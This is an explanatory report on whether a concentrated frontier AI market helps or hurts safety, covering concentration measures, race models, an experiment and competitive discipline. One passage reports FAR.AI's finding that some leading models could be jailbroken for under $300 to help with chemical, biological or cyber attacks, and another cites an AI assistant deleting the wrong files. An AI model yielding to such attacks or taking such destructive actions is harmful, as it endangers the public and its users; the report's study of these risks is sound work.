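# Does a Concentrated Frontier AI Market Help or Hurt Safety?

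## How concentrated is frontier AI development?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people who worry about the dangers of those systems disagree about whether having so few developers helps safety. Some think it does, because governments can monitor a few developers, protect them from theft and perhaps get them to agree to slow down. Others think a few developers face too little pressure to be careful, gain too much power and leave everyone else dependent on the same systems. Both sides tend to assume the field is concentrated, but how concentrated it looks depends a good deal on what one counts.

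This report is about general-purpose models, large programs that can write, code, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Training requires data centers full of specialized chips and produces a very long list of numbers called parameters or "weights". Some developers sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep on their own servers. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can run and modify them.

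### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is how much of a market a few firms account for. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among 100 firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the largest firm in the example has 40 percent of the market but accounts for more than half of the index.

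In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classify a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 400, to 3,400.

### Who is at the frontier

On a strict count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the only frontier developers, and all three are American. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, put the number at "three, maybe three and a half" in their essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), with Elon Musk's xAI as the half. A looser count, which includes xAI and other developers near the frontier, comes to at least nine. It adds Meta and at least four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI,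 which publish the weights of many of their models.

The gaps between the leading developers are small in calendar time. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on it. By late November 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tied at about 174, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Google was third with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called that the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. The eight-point gap is rough because the scores are a month apart. For comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the closed frontier by an average of eight points, or about four months.

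Many developers are clustered around fifth place. Many of those behind the leaders release open-weight models, so the lag of these models is the best available measure of how far the followers trail. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days after closed models open-weight models reached the same scores. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

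Other measurements give longer lags, so three months is probably the low end. In cybersecurity, Barry found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and the British government's AI institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to a test they have seen.

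Market shares are harder to pin down, because they swing with the measure:

- **Consumer use.** ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 81 percent of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, and no rival reached 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That alone puts the HHI above 6,500. Yet Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) gave ChatGPT 56.4 percent of web traffic, and Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, had reported a still lower figure in June.
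- **Business use.** a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56 percent of what large companies spend on models. Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* had Anthropic ahead in 2025 with 40 percent, then OpenAI with 27, Google with 21 and Meta with 8, for an HHI of roughly 2,830. The venture firm a16z is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* pointed out. The other figures go back to Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Each firm's survey put its own holding first.
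- **Revenue.** Anthropic reported about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, extrapolating from recent sales, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh put OpenAI's figure at about $70 billion.

The usage and spending figures disagree about who leads and by how much, but all of them imply an index well above 1,800.

### Does the market tend toward monopoly?

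A market with three leading firms today could later have one or ten. A market is a natural monopoly if a single firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two firms could. For any output Q split into Q₁ and Q₂, the cost C(Q) is then less than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Railways are the textbook example, because a second track along the same route mostly duplicates the first.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the most capable AI models tend toward natural monopoly. Training is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of users grows. One model can also serve many industries, which makes a single large developer cheaper than several specialized ones. Newcomers struggle because chips, data and talent are scarce and existing developers benefit from having started first. In a revised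 version, Korinek and Vipra (2024) wrote more cautiously of a tendency toward concentration. They cited estimates of $100 million to train GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's Gemini, with spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripling each year.

Goldstein and Salib answer that the fixed cost must be compared with demand. They estimate that in 2025 OpenAI would spend about $1 billion to train a leading model and perhaps $5 billion to run it for all its users, and would take in more than $10 billion in revenue. One firm could serve that market for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion in total, so the market meets the formal test for a natural monopoly. But revenue would cover both firms' costs, with $3 billion to spare, provided that they don't undercut each other until prices cover only running costs. If they did, neither would recover its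 training costs. Goldstein and Salib think differences between products help firms avoid this, because some users prefer Claude, Anthropic's model, for its manner or its code and would pay for it even if a rival were cheaper.

Their main argument is that matching the best model six months later is cheap. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has halved about every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with computing, so a slightly worse model can cost far less. Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which the company reported training for just over $5 million in late 2024. GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million and performed much worse.

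At the halving rate Goldstein and Salib cite, waiting six months saves a follower about 40 percent. If frontier budgets triple yearly, the leader's model of six months ago cost a little under 60 percent of the current one. Together, these mean the follower pays about a third of what the leader is paying now. A third of a ten-billion-dollar training run is still more than most companies can afford. DeepSeek evidently spent much less than this estimate would suggest. Critics object that its cost figure leaves out the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too. Followers can also take a shortcut by training on a leader's outputs. Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Who will provide AI to the world?*, noted early on that researchers had made a rough copy of ChatGPT that way.

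The other possible cause of monopoly is user data. More users give a company more data, which improves its model and attracts more users. Hopkins and colleagues thought in 2023 that this loop had not yet started but soon might. Goldstein and Salib argue that user data has since become less important, because developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. This depends much more on good problems and practice environments than on chat logs. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could regain its importance if models have to learn physical trades by directing people on the job.

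The evidence from 2026 fits Goldstein and Salib's account of followers fairly well. Open-weight models lag by close to the six months they describe, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two Chinese open models could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. At the frontier, though, the sums involved now exceed the essay's $1 billion. Anthropic's filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, though these cover serving customers as well as training. The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest, because Vipra and Korinek also expected intense competition behind the frontier. Whether followers can keep up may depend mainly on a scenario that Korinek and Vipra put in a footnote, in which a model able to improve itself without human help could cause a follower six months behind to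 fall further behind every month.

### Four things under one word

Arguments about concentration often confuse four different facts. The simplest is the number of developers. Another is the size of the lead. Three companies are in a close race if they are a few weeks apart, but one is clearly ahead if they are two years apart.

Korinek and Vipra listed Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon as investors in Anthropic. Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind, so it has a stake in two of the three leaders. Goldstein and Salib reply that the big investors do not control these startups outright and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. The more weight one gives this reply, the more reasonable it is to count the three leaders as independent decision-makers.

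Finally, the count depends on which countries it includes. US officials can enforce a US law against the leading American developers, and there are only three of them. Anyone who wants AI development to slow worldwide has to count the Chinese developers too.

A market with few leading companies can still be competitive. In early 2024, Korinek and Vipra saw only two companies at the top but described them as close to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which two sellers of the same product undercut each other until the price barely covers running costs. Goldstein and Salib point to an eightfold price cut, within about eight months, between OpenAI's o3 and its better successor, GPT-5. Companies' rankings also change. Anthropic ranked sixth on the test that Korinek and Vipra used in 2024, behind Mistral, Inflection and 01.AI, and now shares first place. You and Bye (2026) recount in *An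 update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic's yearly revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly to $65 billion by the end of July 2026, which took it past OpenAI.

Parekh noted that the two companies' top models now have exactly the same list price, which can result from either hard competition or a lack of it. Still, a market with an HHI of 3,000 can have a great deal of rivalry. Goldstein and Salib even suggest that the present structure may be close to ideal for innovation, though anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe is unlikely to see that as an advantage.

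### What "safety" covers

"Safety" also needs defining. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. A slightly different division works better for the question of concentration. The first danger is accidents and loss of control, where a system fails or acts in ways that its makers did not intend and cannot stop. The second is misuse, where someone uses a working system to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. The third is abuse of power by the people who control the systems, whether executives or a government that commands them.

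Concentration can reduce some risks while increasing others. Suppose the number of frontier developers fell from ten to one, and the remaining developer had excellent security. Misuse would probably fall, because criminals would have only one supplier, which could turn them away. But the people running that developer would control AI that no one else could match, so abuse of power would become a much larger worry. The risk of accidents could rise or fall. Open-weight release has roughly the opposite effect, because it spreads capability widely and lets users remove the safeguards.

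Two ideas from economics explain why developers might be less careful than everyone would like. The first is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. In an invented example, an extra month of testing costs a developer $100 million in delayed sales and cuts the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage by one percentage point. On average, the testing averts $1 billion of damage, ten times its cost. But if the developer would bear only 5 percent of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the testing saves it just $50 million, so it skips the testing.

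In a race to the bottom, rivals each cut safety to keep up, until all are less safe than any of them wanted. If the developer's share of the damage rises to 15 percent, the test is worth $150 million to it, so it would run the test if it were alone in the market. But if a rival would win customers worth $200 million from it during the delay, each company does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both then end up worse off than if both had tested.

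Vipra and Korinek had this second problem in mind when they wrote that concentration might let developers take better account of safety risks. Merging the two rivals would end the race, and the merged company would run the test. But a merger would not fix the externality, because a monopolist that bore only 5 percent of the damage would also skip the test.

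## Does a race with more developers carry more risk?

One rival can be enough to make a company skip a safety test it would have run without competition, but additional rivals don't necessarily increase the risk further. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of an AI race. In most of them, risk rises with the number of developers, although in one model risk is highest with two developers and falls as more join. The models cover only accidents and loss of control, not misuse or abuse of power.

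### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that this literature starts from. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

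A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much skill counts toward a team's score. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to that score, so skill usually decides the race at μ = 5, but recklessness can easily outweigh it at μ = 0.5.

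Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the chance of disaster if that team wins, so its expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. Adding teams doesn't change the gain from lowering safety, but it reduces the expected loss because each team is less likely to win.

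If each team instead knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, and weak ones take risks to keep up. A team with capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, and the most capable team always wins.

If all capabilities are public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. It can trade its lead for safety, so its safety level is Δ/e (again up to 1), where Δ is the gap between the top two teams. With n teams, the average gap is μ/(n + 1), so more teams mean a smaller lead and less safety on average.

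With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two in only one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two only once the chance of disaster is below about 5 percent. This happens sooner if teams mind losing less. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

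Today's frontier is closest to the case of public capabilities, because developers sell their models and outsiders score them within days. In the race model, extra teams always add risk in that case unless the risk is already zero. But the race model is too extreme to take literally, because in it a leader with no lead would take no precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in late November 2026, and both companies take precautions.

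### A model in which two is the worst number

Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about extra rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, each player chooses how loosely to restrain a new technology. A looser technology is more powerful, but beyond some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest player. If no catastrophe occurs, the players compete for a prize, and player i, with looseness xᵢ, wins with probability xᵢ^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α. When α is high, a small technological edge nearly decides who wins.

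In any stable outcome in pure strategies, all players are equally loose about safety. A player stricter than the loosest one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens too. How loose they all are depends on the player who wants the prize most.

Adding players weakens the incentive to loosen further, because a small edge is less likely to beat several rivals than one. The gain from a little more looseness is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The main harm doesn't shrink in the same way because, as Polborn points out, a player who dies is just as dead no matter how many others die.

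He works through an example in which the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe and the contest strongly favors the most powerful technology (α = 30). His formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two developers, 39 percent with three and 32 percent with five. A single developer would take no risk because it would have no one to beat. In this example, then, adding a second developer raises the chance of catastrophe by 42 percentage points, and adding three more lowers it by only 10.

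The result holds only if the player keenest to win values the prize no more than it fears the catastrophe. The figures also describe the safest stable outcome. An outcome where every player is completely reckless is always stable too, and it is the only stable one if α is high enough.

Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues because they make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner can, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's model any player can, whether or not it wins. His assumption looks closer to a market in which several developers have powerful models running at once. But he also assumes that equally loose players all face the same threshold, so a fifth such developer adds no risk of catastrophe. If different developers' systems can fail in different ways, that assumption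 understates the risk of having many developers.

### Speed and safety from one budget

A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper with the opposite main result, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). It models firms racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

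The authors hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. More of the total then goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. This is a race to the bottom, in which a firm that speeds up raises its own chance of winning by lowering its rivals', but the firms as a group gain nothing. In the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work (2026), Dziuda said the race becomes riskier with more firms as they try to outpace one another.

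The paper also finds a critical market size above which a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms keep racing even above that size, because staying out does not protect a firm from a disaster that a rival causes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI would be worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm would lose 1,000 from doom, and the chance of doom is 15 percent. Building AGI is then worth 85 − 150 = −65, so a firm that could stop the whole race would do so. But if two rivals will build it anyway, a firm that drops out still expects to lose 150. If it stays in and has a one in three chance of winning, it expects to lose about 122. It therefore races, and its rivals reason the same way. According to the Harris School's account, this may help explain why some AI executives warn publicly about AI's dangers and call for regulation while still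 investing billions in building it.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race. When the number of firms is below the critical size, the extra resources can still reduce the risk of doom, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that size, they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded market and raise it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggested combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

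### Putting numbers on the race

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a quantitative model of such a race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

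The model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. The hazards over the takeoff period add up to H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The hazard is higher when AI is more capable and when change is rapid. A year of safety research cuts the remaining hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Slowing down helps because developers reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, although they also spend longer at it. If safety research taught them nothing, delay would only add to the danger.

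A catastrophe wipes out every developer's stake. Otherwise, each developer has a business worth B, and one also wins a first-mover prize Π. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The prize's share of everything at stake is π = Π/(Π + NB), where N is the number of developers. With three developers, π is one half.

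Now consider a developer that is level with its rivals and thinking of arriving one month later. Let V, the value of a month, be the amount by which total hazard would fall if every developer waited one more month. A developer that waits alone lowers the total by only V/N, because its own models account for one Nth of the danger. Waiting costs it two things:

- Its profits arrive a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate.
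- Its chance of winning the prize, which was 1/N, falls by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying by the prize Π and dividing by the developer's expected stake, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N.

It waits only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives the hurdle that the value of a month has to clear:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule makes all developers wait together, the hazard falls by the full V and none of them loses ground in the race. As a group, they should accept the delay whenever V ≥ r.

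Gan takes r to be 0.25 percent a month. With three developers, Nr is 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. The hurdle is therefore about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Both parts grow with N because each developer counts a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. With N = 1, the formula reduces to r, so a single developer would move at the same pace as a group under a common rule.

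| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | n/a | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
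| Five racing developers | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Four developers and five get the same result because each already spends everything on capability research apart from the 5 percent reserved for safety.

The 6 percent chance of catastrophe under the common rule depends on a drastic slowdown. Developers would spend almost nothing on capability research and rely on growth in computing power, so takeoff would last nearly six years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent, only slightly lower than in a race between two developers. The benchmark also counts only the developers' own stakes, leaving out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what customers would gain from faster progress.

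One developer acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to the common rule's level, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. The share is similar for milder restraint. If one developer holds itself to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

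Rivals might not slow down at all when one developer does. Near the point where all developers move at the same pace, they slow down in response to a rival's restraint if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B, and speed up if it is less. Gan's baseline, with three developers and a prize of 3B, is exactly at this threshold. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful, and thought competitors should slow down if a firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously. Gan's result suggests that most of the danger can remain even when they do.

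### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's model assumes the 75 percent figure for three developers. He took it and the 18-month takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose the numbers by judgment. He then set κ so that three racing developers would spend exactly 50 percent of their computing on capability research, the share that corresponds to those figures. The model adds an estimate of how the risk would change with two developers, four developers, or a common rule.

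Those changes depend heavily on κ, the value of a head start. Halving κ cuts the risk with three developers from 75 to 49 percent, a bigger drop than removing one developer. Nobody has measured κ for frontier AI. How quickly Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue suggests that early leads in this market don't last long, so κ would be lower, though a lead during takeoff might be harder to reverse.

The baseline also assumes that adding a developer does not in itself add danger. If all developers choose the same pace, the total hazard is the same with five as with two, so each developer accounts for less of it when there are five. This assumption isolates how adding a developer affects incentives, but it is odd, since a company's models don't become less hazardous when another company opens.

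Gan therefore also tries a version in which each developer carries a fixed hazard. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π, which with his numbers is 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each developer may slow down as more join, partly because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake. Total risk still rises with each added developer in every case he calculates, from one to five. Five developers face the same hurdle as two and should move at the same pace, but together they generate two and a half times the hazard. So in this version, adding developers raises risk mainly because each one brings its own hazard, and only partly because they push each other to go faster.

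A lower starting risk changes the results more. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the hurdle for three developers is only 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25 to about 4 percent. The contest for the prize also explains less of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Gan measures this by removing the contest from the model and seeing how far the risk falls. Removing it closes 69 percent of the gap, compared with 91 percent when the starting risk is 75 percent.

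These figures also depend on whether the contest is removed before or after the externality. If each developer already counts the full hazard of its own research, removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent of the gap in the 75 percent case and the last 20 percent in the 25 percent case. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 and 44 percent of the gap. By that average, the externality accounts for more than half of the gap in the lower-risk case, and a measure that only shrank the first-mover prize would leave much of the risk in place.

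Gan's method stops working below a starting risk of about 12 percent, because developers would then race faster than he assumes even with no prize to win. He cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of catastrophe between 5 and 10 percent. Those estimates aren't for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. Still, someone who shares the typical researcher's view has reason to treat the 53, 75 and 81 percent figures as an upper range.

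The share of computing that goes to safety, which Gan fixes, also matters. When he raises it from 5 to 25 percent for all three developers, they race harder and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4 percent. Gan also has each developer pick one pace and keep it, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms pause and restart. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) lets players change course every round. Competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Gan finds that developers would also slow down if all of them published every finding immediately.

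The models of Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn and Gan all imply that a lone developer would be much more careful than two rivals. They differ on how a third or fourth rival changes the risk, and the effect is often modest. Going from five developers to three lowers the risk by six points in Gan's baseline but raises it by seven in Polborn's example. These results only weakly support merging a few companies in a field that would stay competitive. The models give a much stronger reason for a rule that binds all developers, and concentration may help most if it makes such a rule easier to get.

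### How people behave in a race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies to test how people actually behave. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round, 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, far more than anyone was likely to earn from the rounds. Tied players split the prize.

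A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a 10 percent group, which behaved differently from the other two, but the paper's text and one of its captions contradict each other about whether those players were more or less reckless.

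The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis, in which players whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing it themselves. In an analysis of the type registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also caution that a player's moves depend on the whole history of the race, so these associations may not be causal.

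The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe, so players who were behind took more risks. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when players' first moves were excluded. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, however, those further ahead were estimated to play Unsafe slightly more.

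Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third would have made people more reckless. The setback also affected only the player who caused it, while a loss of control over AI could affect everyone. The experiment does suggest that people tend to match a rival's recklessness even when they may lose everything they have earned. If AI companies behave the same way, the conduct of the least careful company could matter more than whether there are three or five.

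## Does competition push developers to be careful?

Rivalry can also make a company more careful. Customers and staff who think a developer is careless can move to a rival, and investors can put their money elsewhere. Other developers then have a reason to make safety a selling point. This pressure is called competitive discipline, and a monopolist mostly escapes it because it has no rivals.

Staff departures over safety have had large consequences at least once. Choi and colleagues point out that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they were unhappy with how OpenAI handled safety. That gave safety-minded researchers another place to work, but it also added another competitor. Anthropic has since lost people over similar complaints. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2026, wrote that staff there constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most.

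### When buyers reward safety

Customers can push a seller to be careful if they know how safe its product is and if they are the ones who get hurt. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain that an unsafe product then sells less or for a lower price, and the seller's reputation suffers. Many everyday AI faults meet both conditions. A programmer whose AI assistant deletes the wrong files will notice quickly and can try another company's model the same day.

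The argument that competition makes developers careful doesn't hold for rare disasters. Buyers can't inspect a neural network for hidden dangers, and even its developer may be overconfident about it. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents doesn't help if the first accident is irreversible. Many of the victims would also be people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues compare this to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. A company also can't lose more than it has, so a developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage would pay for at most a tenth of it.

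With misuse, the customer may want the harm. Someone planning a cyberattack will look for the developer with the weakest safeguards, so the freedom to switch works against safety. FAR.AI, a safety research group, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that some developers already use, so the weaker companies could have copied their rivals, but competition had not made them do so.

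Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation and liability, along with the market, have made safety failures expensive for them. On that view, some of the care that people credit to competition in older industries comes from the law.

### What a second developer changes

Choi and colleagues model when a firm releases a new AI technology, first for a monopolist and then for two rivals. The technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe technology earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period and gives consumers a further benefit of C. An unsafe one does damage D to society, and the firm pays L of that in liability.

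There are two periods. A firm that releases in the first period learns for certain whether its technology is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run its own tests, which catch an unsafe technology with probability β, and release in the second period if they find nothing. If both periods count equally, the monopolist's expected payoffs are:

- Release now: 2(1 − λ) − λL
- Test first: (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L

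Releasing now is better for the developer if λ is below 1/(1 + βL). The calculation for society is the same, except that the benefit is 1 + C instead of 1 and the damage is D instead of L. The two thresholds for λ are equal if L = D/(1 + C).

Suppose C is 3, the damage D is 100 and tests catch 80 percent of unsafe technologies. The firm keeps a quarter of the benefit, so it should bear a quarter of the damage, or 25. It will then release without testing only if the risk is below 4.8 percent, which is also the best threshold for society. If the firm pays only 5, it will release without testing at any risk up to 20 percent.

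A second firm can distort when firms release, even if liability is set correctly. In the model, two firms that release together split the market equally. A firm that releases one period earlier and proves safe keeps a share k of the market, where k is more than half. Choi and colleagues focus on cases where an early release loses money in the first period, which gives a firm some reason to wait.

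**Premature release.** If in-house tests are perfect, an early release teaches the firms nothing extra, and together they would earn the most if both waited. But each can gain by releasing first. This gain is (k − ½) times the chance that both technologies are safe.

For example, suppose the risk is 20 percent, the liability is 4.5 and the early firm's share is 64 percent. A firm that releases alone in the first period loses 0.10 on average. If the two technologies are unrelated, both are safe 64 percent of the time and the head start is worth 0.09, less than the loss. If they are identical, both are safe 80 percent of the time and the head start is worth 0.11, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.

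Similarity has this effect because a head start helps a firm only against a rival whose product is also safe. If the rival's technology proves unsafe, the rival leaves and the firm gets the whole market even if it didn't hurry. The leading AI models have similar designs, so they may well have the same flaws.

However, firms may still race when their technologies are unrelated. If one firm in the example releases early, the other can do the same and bear only 0.05, half of the first-period loss. A head start is worth 0.09, so the second firm gains by releasing early too. Both firms may wait, or both may rush because each expects the other to.

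Buyers' caution can add to the rush by rewarding the firm that releases first. Choi and colleagues note that the early firm's larger share may partly reflect a premium for a product that has already proved safe.

When in-house tests are imperfect, a firm can learn more about whether its technology is safe by waiting for a rival to release first. Suppose the two firms' technologies are identical, the risk is 26 percent and in-house tests catch three-quarters of unsafe technologies. With the other numbers unchanged, a firm that went first would earn 0.04 on average, while a rival that waited to see the result would earn 0.27. If both waited, each would earn 0.11. Neither firm wants to go first, although together they would earn more if one did.

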